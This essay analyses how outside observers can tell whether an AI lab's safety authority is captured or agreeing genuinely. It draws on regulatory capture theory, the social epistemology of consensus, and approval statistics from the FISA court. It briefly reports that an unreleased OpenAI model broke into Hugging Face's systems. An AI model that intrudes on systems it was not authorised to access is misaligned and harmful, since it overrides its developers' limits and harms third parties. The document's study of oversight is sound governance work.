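# Telling captured assent from genuine agreement in the decisions of an AI lab's safety authority

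## What a lab's safety authority decides, and what outsiders can see

A safety authority is the body inside an AI lab that can approve, delay or halt training runs and releases on safety grounds. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and a release makes the finished model available to customers or, sometimes, only to the lab's own staff. The case for a separate body is that the people who built a model and want to see it used are badly placed to judge alone whether it is too dangerous.

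The arrangement protects the public only if the authority decides independently. The authority may instead be captured, meaning that an interested party repeatedly steers its decisions away from the public interest. A captured authority can go on meeting, asking questions and signing approvals much as before, so an outside observer may see no difference. An outside observer is anyone who judges the authority without sitting on it or working for the lab, such as a journalist, auditor or legislator.

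The problem would be most severe in a lab that several governments own jointly. Advocates have proposed such a lab, but nobody has built one, so the evidence on how to recognise capture comes from the safety bodies of AI companies and from older institutions with similar jobs, such as regulators, courts and expert committees.

### How a review runs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail the company's procedure for handling AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has two danger thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by existing routes, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, so a review can concern a model's training as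 well as its launch.

A review begins when staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and end the review. If it is unsure, it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

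If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

A halt stops or delays a run or release until the lab meets some condition, and it may not look like a refusal. An authority that takes its work seriously might send a submission back twice, get a weak safeguard replaced, and then approve. An outsider who sees only the approval does not see where the members used their judgment. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes conditions more likely than an outright refusal.

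The chair of OpenAI's group makes any final decision the group needs, whereas a body of equal members would vote. The group then sends its recommendation and rationale to the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate, who decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

The quality of this process depends on who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute on that point. The Financial Times had reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and spread its work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but confirmed that separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement now report to the head of safety. In both accounts, OpenAI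 employees write the reports that the advisory group reads. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on that evidence, but doesn't have to.

Reviews of training runs are less settled than reviews of releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published only in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.) OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

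### The bodies that exist

OpenAI's advisory group does not quite meet the definition of a safety authority given above. It advises the people whose projects it reviews, and those people appoint its members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and management then decides whether to reappoint them.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would become a four-member independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that chief executive Sam Altman had left the committee, which observers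 read as giving it more independence. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. He can observe the for-profit company's board meetings but has no seat on that board.

Outside pressure has strengthened the committee's position on paper. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers another term the most important, one that requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions on safety and security. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

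The committee can review a release decision, but the chief executive makes it and the board can reverse it. A release goes ahead if no director questions it. In that case, the procedure doesn't require a vote that somebody could later inspect, whether the committee studied the release closely and agreed with it or hardly looked at it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

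Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work differently. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose role is to help put the policy into effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from management. Anthropic intended its trustees to have no financial interest in the company and gave them the power to elect a majority of its board. Since version 3.2 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) adopted in April, the Trust can also request an external review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has to brief the Trust regularly.

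The Trust does not ordinarily vote on each model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the exception. Both the board and the Trust must approve Anthropic's decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that its model adds to what other developers' models already create. That argument is attractive to a company that wants to release a model, so it is sensible to require a second approval.

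Most companies document less than these two. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, three companies scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the rest scored 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% on internal audit. The team noted that many policies leave unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only published documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The documents still matter a great deal to outsiders, because it is hard to notice when a company departs from a procedure it hasn't published.

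### A joint international lab

Advocates of a joint lab tend to model it on either CERN or Intelsat. CERN, the European physics laboratory, belongs to its member states, and each has one vote on the governing council. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded by a group of countries in 1964, tied votes to investment, which gave the United States a majority at the start. These models can help designers decide who pays and who votes. But neither organisation has a central body that can stop the main work on safety grounds, so the designers of a joint AI lab would need another model for their safety authority, most likely the company bodies just described.

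They would also have to protect it from more parties. In a company the obvious threat is management, which controls the evidence, sets the timetable and answers for the budget. Management of a joint lab would have the same means and, with a costly programme to defend, much the same motives. The other possible captors are member states, which would probably fund the lab and nominate members of the authority. Some would want the most capable model early, for military or economic reasons. If votes were weighted by funding, one large contributor might be able to swing a decision, whereas with equal votes a state would need allies.

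A government and the lab's management could each capture the safety authority, and they may want different things. The government might want a halt because a rival is gaining more from the lab than it is, while management wants to continue. An authority that gave in to the government would look strict even though it was captured.

### What a full record would hold

The decision record is everything the authority leaves behind about a decision. Outsiders today get either a summary or nothing for most parts of it. The table compares what an observer would want with what OpenAI has published or promised to publish.

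| Part of the record | What a full version would hold | What outsiders get from OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | The evidence as the team first sent it, with its known weaknesses | A summary of test scope and results for major releases, with redactions where the company sees a need |
| Changes | Each request from the authority and what the team did about it | The safeguards in place at the end, for models beyond the High threshold |
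| Votes | Who voted which way, and in what order | Nothing; the policy describes no vote in the advisory group |
| Reasons | The authority's own explanation, written at the time | The company's reasoning for the release |
| Dates | Submission, requests, decision, and both the planned and the actual release | The release date, and occasionally the date of a finding |
| Dissents | Objections, with names or at least numbers | No commitment to publish them |

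Much of the missing material exists, or should. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy for Californian and European law, says the company also records why it finds a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This record would be unusually useful to outsiders because it commits the company in advance to what would change its mind. However, the policy only promises to publish details from the risk assessment, which may not include the justification.

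Anthropic's Risk Reports, as GovAI describes them, also explain why the company chose to continue development and deployment. But these are again the company's reasons, so if a reviewer argued against the decision and lost, a reader of the report might never learn of it.

A halt that OpenAI announced in August 2026 shows how uneven the public record can be even when a company is fairly open. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI said it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Outsiders therefore know the dates, the grounds and a good deal of technical detail, but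 not which body ordered the pause. The advisory group may have recommended it, the board committee may have insisted on it, or management may have decided alone, and these possibilities have very different implications for whether OpenAI has a working safety authority.

Some outsiders can see more than the public. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that independent evaluators would work on site to examine its models and safeguards. Everyone else has to rely on what is published. Kolter, for instance, declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release.

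Suppose a joint international lab has a safety authority whose nine members decide by majority vote. In its first three years, the authority receives 24 submissions, some for training runs and some for releases. It approves all 24. The lab publishes that figure and a short notice of each approval.

An observer with only those notices cannot tell how much any submission changed before the vote, whether the nine members ever disagreed, or whether a worse submission would have failed.

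## Captured assent and genuine agreement defined

Each of those 24 approvals could be captured assent or genuine agreement. An approval is captured assent if the authority would have given it whatever the safety evidence showed, because an interested party wanted it. An approval is genuine agreement if the members relied on their own assessment and would have refused had the evidence been sufficiently worse. Both definitions depend on what the authority would have done with a submission it never received, so an observer can't look up which kind an approval was.

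Political scientists have studied capture for decades, mostly in government agencies. Philosophers have asked, relatedly, when agreement among scientists shows that they know something.

### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. Regulation is captured only if it is repeatedly steered away from the public interest and in favour of the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They write of industry for convenience and allow that other interests, such as labour unions, could also capture regulation, so the definition also covers a lab's management or a member state.

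Capture in this sense is a condition of the authority over time, whereas captured assent is a property of a single approval. A manager might bully a sound authority into one bad approval and never succeed again. A thoroughly captured authority would still approve many harmless models that any competent reviewer would have approved, so its capture would change only a few decisions.

Carpenter and Moss set three standards for anyone who alleges capture:

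- The claim needs a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the public interest required that is definite enough for somebody to show that it is wrong.
- It needs evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the special interest.
- It needs evidence that the interested party intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

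All three are hard to meet for a lab's safety authority. The lab's published danger thresholds could serve as the model of the public interest, but the lab probably wrote them, and a lax threshold may itself be a result of capture. A new authority has no earlier record against which to show a shift, so an observer would have to compare its decisions with the wording of the thresholds or with what independent evaluators would have decided. Intent is even harder to show, because the conversations that would reveal it take place in private.

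Carpenter and Moss argue that the usual evidence of capture, a motive or a gain, proves little. A regulated firm nearly always has a motive. The economist Roger Noll, whom they quote, pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, adds that a regulator's decisions may match an industry's wishes because the industry's interest and the public's happen to coincide. This is quite likely in an AI lab, since management wants to release safe models and the authority should want that too.

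One example in the book is a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Later writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. As Carpenter and Moss note, it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

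The three standards are so demanding that Carpenter and Moss struggle to name an American case that meets them. The closest, they think, is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control airlines' entry into the market. At congressional hearings on the board in 1975, a Justice Department official said that regulators generally favoured the people they were supposed to regulate. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find proof of intent and action elusive. An outsider who has only a lab's published notices has far less evidence.

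They also object to treating capture as all or nothing. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without any. A weakly captured safety authority might approve whatever the chief executive cared about most and still make staff fix defects in everything else. A strongly captured one would do net harm, most plausibly because its approvals reassured governments that would otherwise have insisted on their own tests.

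Capture can also make regulation either stricter or weaker. The economist George Stigler, who shaped the modern theory, was mainly concerned with established firms that obtain strict regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. Managers of an AI lab would normally want this second kind, with fewer tests, milder conditions and earlier approvals. A member state that wanted a halt in order to hold back a rival would be more like Stigler's firms.

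Carpenter and Moss believe that people diagnose capture far too often, on evidence that would never support a conviction. This is a fair complaint about scholarship, but a legislator who has to vote on the lab's funding next month can't wait for the archives to open as a scholar can, and "not proven" gives her little help. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standards may miss real cases, and that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data. They also suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Their caution is therefore a reason to say "probably" where one has not shown intent, and to remember that a false accusation does harm, but it doesn't justify presuming that an authority is independent.

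### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an observer who can't independently check whether a group of experts is right may trust their consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. To establish that, the observer has to rule out the other explanations.

One explanation for a consensus is luck. Somebody who reads the time from a stopped watch at the right moment has a true belief but doesn't know the time. A captured authority that approves a harmless model is right in the same way. A second explanation is what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, where something systematically misleads the experts despite their best efforts. The third is a non-cognitive consensus, which people would probably have formed whether or not the view was true.

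Captured assent is a non-cognitive consensus brought about by an interested party, but experts can also reach a non-cognitive consensus on their own. Miller takes an example from the historian and philosopher John Beatty. In 1956, leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed sharply about what doses were safe but hid this in the report. According to Beatty, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. The members of a safety authority might likewise hide their disagreements to protect their own standing, and an observer who noticed the false unity would be wrong to blame the lab.

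Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. All of them are matters of degree.

**Social calibration** means that the parties share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they agree to the same thing. Miller's counterexample is the final document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. One scholar believes it gained consent partly because it left terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation. Similarly, if some members of a safety authority take "adequate safeguards" to mean protection against amateurs and others take it to mean protection against trained biologists, a unanimous vote that the safeguards are adequate hides a disagreement.

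**Apparent consilience of evidence** means that different lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and that the group has not ignored or suppressed any that seem to contradict it. An approval based on automated tests, attacks by human experts and laboratory studies is stronger than one based on three rounds of the same automated test. Miller asks only that the evidence appear to agree, because experts have several respectable ways to weigh mixed evidence that can give different answers.

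**Social diversity** means that the people who agree differ in background and interests. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several types of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. The consensus looks solid until an observer learns that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The funding is then a better explanation for the agreement than the truth of the claim is, even though the evidence has not changed.

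Diversity is harder to achieve than it seems, because different interests can favour the same conclusion. For about thirty years, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, although the main cause was bacterial. Miller traces the error to several separate influences. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients took for years. On a joint lab's safety authority, one state's nominee might favour a release for its military value, another's for economic growth and a third's for national prestige. The nominees would look diverse but agree on the release for reasons unrelated to safety.

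Miller's later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports an objection to the diversity condition from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga. He holds that a rigorous enough procedure for assessing all the evidence makes social diversity unnecessary in principle, and that too much diversity can get in the way. Stegenga may be right about readers who can inspect the procedure and the evidence. Miller's condition is more useful to an outsider who sees neither but knows who the members are and who nominated them.

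Agreement can be genuine without amounting to knowledge, because nine members may examine the evidence honestly, approve, and still be wrong. But agreement that meets Miller's conditions is hard to explain by one party's wishes, so meeting them is also evidence against capture.

### The counterfactual test

Suppose a lab's policy requires safeguards that block at least 95 of every 100 expert attempts to extract dangerous help from a model. A team submits a model whose safeguards block 97, management presses for approval, and the authority approves. An observer who could read the members' minds would ask whether they would have refused if the safeguards had blocked only 60, and whether they would have approved the actual submission without that pressure.

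The table sets out the main possibilities. In every row, the authority approved the real submission under pressure.

| What the approval was | 60 of 100, with pressure | 97 of 100, no pressure | 60 of 100, no pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine agreement | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Captured assent to a model the members thought safe | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Captured assent to a model the members thought unsafe | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
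| A concession at the margin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Negligence | Approve | Approve | Approve |

An observer needs to ask both questions. If she asked only about pressure, she would miss captured assent to a safe model, where the pressure didn't change the decision but would have decided a worse case. Asking only about worse evidence would lead her to mistake negligence for capture, since negligent members approve everything, even without pressure, because they don't read the submissions.

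The marginal concession fits neither definition. The members doubted the safeguards and gave way because management pressed them, but they would have refused something much worse. One such concession may be ordinary human weakness. A long series of them, always urged by management and in its favour, would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, even if the authority could still stop a disaster.

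### Hard cases

**A bribed member**, who takes money or the promise of a job in return for her vote, would approve the 60 as readily as the 97. Proof of the deal would establish the intent and action that are usually missing, but an accuser would still have to show that the deal turned the authority's decisions against the public interest. Even if she would have approved the model without the bribe, her vote is captured assent, because she had given up the power to refuse.

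**A member who is threatened.** Carpenter and Moss describe models of capture in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives way because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation. A member in this position keeps her own opinion and would vote differently if the threat disappeared. Miller's extreme example, borrowed from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, is Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko, whose opponents risked the Gulag. In a lab, the threat could be as mild as losing a seat. OpenAI's management decides each year whether to reappoint the members of its advisory group, and a member serving under such a rule might vote to please management without being told to. Her approval would fail the pressure test, even though an investigator would find no threat to report.

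**A member who has absorbed the lab's outlook.** The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that industries can get the results of capture without bribes or threats. Kwak calls this cultural capture and says it works because regulators favour the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social networks. In experiments, people trusted members of their own group more even when the groups were arbitrary, and offered more money to strangers labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random.

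Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when a team setting up the new US consumer finance agency visited a large bank. An executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for a member of the team, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The counterfactual test is hard to apply to a culturally captured member. She would refuse if the evidence were sufficiently worse, but her idea of "sufficiently" has moved towards the lab's. It is also unclear what removing the pressure would mean. If the lab's staff stopped inviting her to lunch tomorrow, she would still think as they do, so one would have to imagine her whole career without them.

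She may also have changed her mind for good reasons. A member who was full of fear when she joined the authority, and then saw twenty models turn out harmless, should be calmer about the next one. Kwak says that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalled that the hard part of the work was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough.

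Carpenter and Moss apply the same standards to cultural capture as to any other kind, so a drift in outlook counts only if the industry deliberately produced it for its own benefit and at the public's expense. Kwak accepts that cultural capture won't always meet this definition, but warns that a system which guards only against material self-interest is open to every other kind of influence. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The lab's blame depends on whether it cultivated the member on purpose, but the reliability of her vote does not. An observer who cares about reliability should judge the member's decisions against a fixed standard, such as the 95 in the policy, rather than her own sense of what is acceptable.

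Suppose an honest and attentive member relies on the lab for all her data. She would refuse a model if she knew its safeguards had defeated only 60 attempts, but lab employees run the tests and write the reports. If they would have reported 97 instead of 60 to get the approval, the authority would have approved the model whatever the tests found, because an interested party wanted it to. Its approval is therefore captured assent, even though none of its members has been captured.

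To catch this case, "worse evidence" in the test has to include evidence that the lab holds and the members never see. The test also has to separate deliberate concealment from mistakes. If the lab's own testing is poor, the lab is misled along with the members, and the approval is an honest error. Subtler methods than concealment can also work. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whom Kwak cites, describes interest groups that overwhelm an agency with complex information. An authority with a small staff and a deadline might receive every relevant result and still be unable to find the one that matters.

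A member may object privately and stay silent, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition in which a person's private preference is the one she would express without social pressure, and she falsifies it by expressing a different one. If five of nine members privately want a halt and each believes she is alone, the authority may approve by nine votes to none when a secret ballot would have gone five to four for a halt.

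Whether this is captured assent depends on where the pressure came from. If managers sit in the room and sigh at every objection, they may well have intended to silence the members. If the members simply dislike quarrelling with each other, as the geneticists of 1956 did in public, then the authority has a serious defect, but nobody has captured it. This kind of silence also differs from herding, in which a member votes with those who voted before her.

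**A member who accepts a compromise.** Suppose a member wants ten more weeks of testing and most of her colleagues want none. She agrees to approve a release limited to a few hundred customers, though she doesn't believe this is the best decision. As Miller points out, a group can accept a view as its common position without each member believing it, and people may accept things for practical reasons. She would have refused without the limit, so her vote still depends on safety and counts as genuine agreement.

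The answer changes if she got something else in return. If a nominee votes for a release because another state has promised her government a larger share of the lab's computing power, she has also compromised, but the evidence no longer matters to her vote. The two compromises might look much the same in the minutes.

### Two authorities with the same record

Two hypothetical labs each have a nine-member authority that publishes a complete decision record. For one model, the two records match word for word. In both, the team submitted its evidence on 1 March. On 10 March the authority asked for a stronger filter against biological misuse, and on 2 April the team supplied one. On 9 April all nine members approved the model and gave twelve pages of reasons.

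In one lab, the members had found the weak filter themselves. In the other, management had left the weakness in for the members to find, told them to ask about it and drafted the twelve pages. If the team had refused to change the filter, the independent authority would have refused approval and the captured one would have given it. The team didn't refuse, so this difference doesn't appear in either record.

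More records of the same sort would not help, as long as the captured lab's management never submitted a model with a flaw it was unwilling to fix. An observer would need evidence from outside the record, such as management's messages or a member's account.

Few captors would be this careful, and most captured authorities probably leave some trace. But independent authorities can leave similar traces by accident.

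### Favouritism without capture

In a well-known example, studies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have found that large, established drug companies get quicker approvals than small ones. Although this pattern looks like the result of lobbying, it also arises in a mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) in which no company has any special influence.

The regulator in the model has to decide when to approve a drug. It learns how dangerous the drug is only gradually, as trial results come in. Approval is in effect irreversible, because approving a harmful drug damages the regulator's reputation even if the regulator later withdraws it. Delay has a downside too, because patients are waiting. The regulator therefore does best to approve once its estimate of the danger falls below a limit, which is stricter when the regulator is more uncertain.

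Uncertainty shrinks according to a simple formula. If *s* is the regulator's uncertainty about the drug at the start (a variance, in statistical terms), *t* is the length of the review and σ² is the amount of noise in the trials, the uncertainty that remains is

1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²).

A regulator that has reviewed many drugs from a company knows roughly how careful the company is, so it starts with a smaller *s*. Suppose *s* is 1 for a familiar company and 2 for an unknown one, and σ² is 1. After one unit of time, the regulator's remaining uncertainty is 1/2 for the familiar company and 2/3 for the unknown one. The regulator can apply a less strict limit to the familiar company's drug, and approves it sooner on average.

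The effect can even lead the regulator to approve a drug from a company with a somewhat below-average safety record before one with identical trial results from a company it has never dealt with. The first drug for a disease also tends to get approved faster than later ones, sometimes even when the later ones are better, because patients who already have a treatment press less hard for another. Both patterns arise in Carpenter's model without any capture, though an observer who saw either might well suspect it.

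Drug companies could still have influence if the model is right, and Carpenter notes that real capture could add to both effects. But the model suggests ways to tell the explanations apart. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large companies should shrink or vanish when a researcher compares companies with the same number of earlier submissions. And the advantage of early entrants should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture theory it would depend on how well producers are organised.

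A lab's safety authority would repeatedly review models from the same few teams, so it would have even more opportunity to learn about them than the FDA has with drug companies. If it spent twelve weeks reviewing a team's first model and six reviewing the third, it might have become more lenient, or it might have learned which of the team's tests it could trust.

### From proof to probability

An indicator is an observable feature of the record that somebody uses as evidence for or against capture, such as faster reviews of a familiar team. An innocent explanation is a cause other than capture that would produce the same indicator. In this example, familiarity is one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the observation is if the authority is captured than if it is not.

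The observer also needs a prior probability, which is how likely she thought capture was before seeing the indicator. Suppose she puts it at 20%. She then learns that the authority has halved its review time for a familiar team. She estimates that 80% of captured authorities and 60% of independent ones would do this. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such authorities, 20 are captured, and 16 of those have halved their review times. The other 80 are independent, and 48 of those have also halved theirs. Of the 64 authorities that show the indicator, 16 are captured, so the observer should raise her estimated probability of capture from 20% to 25%. The indicator is very weak evidence of capture because most independent authorities show it, as do most captured ones.

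Now suppose she instead sees an authentic message in which a manager offers a member a job in exchange for a vote. Perhaps such a message would come to light in only 5% of captured authorities. The figure for independent ones might be 0.1%, since managers sometimes make offers that members turn down. The likelihood ratio is 50, so her probability of capture rises from 20% to about 93%. A rare indicator can therefore be strong evidence, though she learns almost nothing if she finds no such message.

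The same reasoning applies to agreement. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose argument Miller discusses, held that one expert's agreement with another is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the first expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. If a member would approve any model, her approval is no evidence that this one is safe, however distinguished she is.

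The percentages in these examples are invented, and nobody has data on joint AI labs from which to calculate real ones. An observer can base a rough prior on the authority's design, such as who appoints the members, who pays them and who writes the reports they read. Observers will start from different priors. On learning of the faster reviews, someone who began at 50% would move to 57%, while a more trusting colleague who began at 20% would move to 25%. They would still disagree about the authority even though they gave the indicator the same weight.

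## Approval and halt rates

The easiest indicator to collect is the share of submissions that an authority approves. The hypothetical joint lab's authority approved all 24 of its submissions, and many people would call it a rubber stamp without looking further. Their reasoning, spelled out, runs as follows:

1. Some of the submissions that reach the authority don't deserve approval.
2. Members who judged for themselves would notice most of these and refuse them.
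3. Their refusals would appear in the published count.
4. The count contains no refusals.
5. So the members are probably not judging for themselves.

This argument is flawed, although its conclusion follows well enough if the premises are true. Critics of a secretive American court have made the same argument for years, and the replies to them show where the flaw is.

### A court that almost never refuses

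The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, decides whether US agencies may carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges from the federal district courts. Its proceedings are *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012, agencies made 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Many journalists, legal scholars and members of Congress took this as a sign that the court was failing at its job.

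Conor Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replies that agencies file the requests they expect to win, so the requests are not a representative sample of the surveillance they would like to carry out. Applications take time to prepare, and government lawyers want to avoid losing in front of judges they will meet again. An agency that has filed 33,900 requests can also predict fairly well whether the next one will be approved. As a result, few undeserving requests reach a judge.

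In an ordinary lawsuit, both sides have reason to settle when they can foresee the result, so the cases that reach trial tend to be uncertain. An agency that wants a warrant has nobody to settle with. It can only file or give up, so it files the applications that are likely to succeed and drops the rest.

This explains a high approval rate but not quite a near-perfect one, since an agency might still submit a request with an 80% chance of approval. Clarke attributes the near-perfect rate to the court's procedure. Staff lawyers analyse each application, the judge on duty forms a preliminary view, and a staff lawyer tells the government that view. The government can then add information before it submits a final version. An agency with a doubtful request learns how to make it acceptable or that it should drop it, so hardly any uncertain requests are left when the judge formally rules.

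Courts that hear requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps approve them about as often as the surveillance court approves its own. They approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, federal courts approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants that let police search a place and tell the owner later. Judges in both kinds of proceeding apply a more demanding test than the surveillance court and come from a politically more varied bench, but they still approve nearly everything. Clarke uses these figures to argue against two explanations for the surveillance court's approval rate. James Carr, a former judge of that court, attributed it to the low standard of proof in the law, and press reports pointed to the many Republican appointees among its judges.

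Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, argued in *The Data on FISA Warrants* (2013) that the surveillance court is tougher than the ordinary courts, which refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. In Clarke's longer series, however, the surveillance court refused a smaller share of requests, about one in 3,100, compared with about one in 1,400 for the ordinary courts. Refusals are so rare in both that the ranking hardly matters.

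Clarke accepts as credible the objection that the ordinary courts may be rubber stamps too. The comparison shows that near-perfect approval rates are normal in one-sided proceedings of this kind, so the rate can't single out one court as captured, but it doesn't show that any of the courts is doing its job well. The ordinary courts do have one extra safeguard, because prosecutors usually use wiretap evidence at a trial, where a challenge from the defendant may eventually expose a careless approval. The surveillance court generally lacks this check, and a lab's safety authority would lack it too unless a released model did visible harm.

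The same selection would happen with a dishonest court. If the judges approved whatever the government wanted, agencies would learn this and send in worse requests, and the approval rate would again be close to 100%. The rate mostly reflects how well applicants can predict the court's decisions, which has little to do with how strict those decisions are. Clarke concludes that the public should care about the substance of what the court approves rather than how often it approves.

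Selection would probably be weaker in an AI lab. Teams would know the danger thresholds, could run many of the tests before submitting, and would face the same members repeatedly. But they would learn far less from 24 submissions in three years than from 33,900, and a new model may raise a question the authority has never considered. A team with a finished model has also already paid to train it. Submitting it costs little by comparison, and approval could be worth billions, so the team may have good reason to submit a model that will probably fail. An honest authority in a lab should therefore see more doubtful submissions than the court does, and refuse or send back more of them.

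### Changes before approval

In October 2013 the surveillance court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months that year had undergone substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The court had not published this figure before. Herb Lin (2015) noted in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* that the official statistics for 2013 record 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%. If Walton's three months were typical, the number of changed applications that year was closer to 390.

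James Boasberg, who presided over the court after Walton's time, gave a similar figure in March 2026. He said that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). A judge might ask, for instance, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer.

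These figures are a serious problem for the rubber-stamp argument. If a fifth or a quarter of the applications come back with questions, it is hard to believe that nobody reads them. The figures suggest that the judges do much of their work before the formal ruling, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

But the changes may not amount to much. Walton's percentage combines changes to the information in an application with changes to the surveillance that the court allowed. A judge who strikes a computer from the list of computers to be monitored protects someone's privacy, but the surveillance stays the same if agents only add a paragraph explaining why they think a suspect uses that computer. Boasberg's examples are mostly requests for more explanation, and Walton did not say how the 24.4% divides between the two types. Clarke found only Walton's assurance that the figure leaves out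 minor technical and typographical changes. Walton and Boasberg were also defending their court against the charge that it was a rubber stamp. As Lin points out, critics can still object that 76% of applications went through unchanged.

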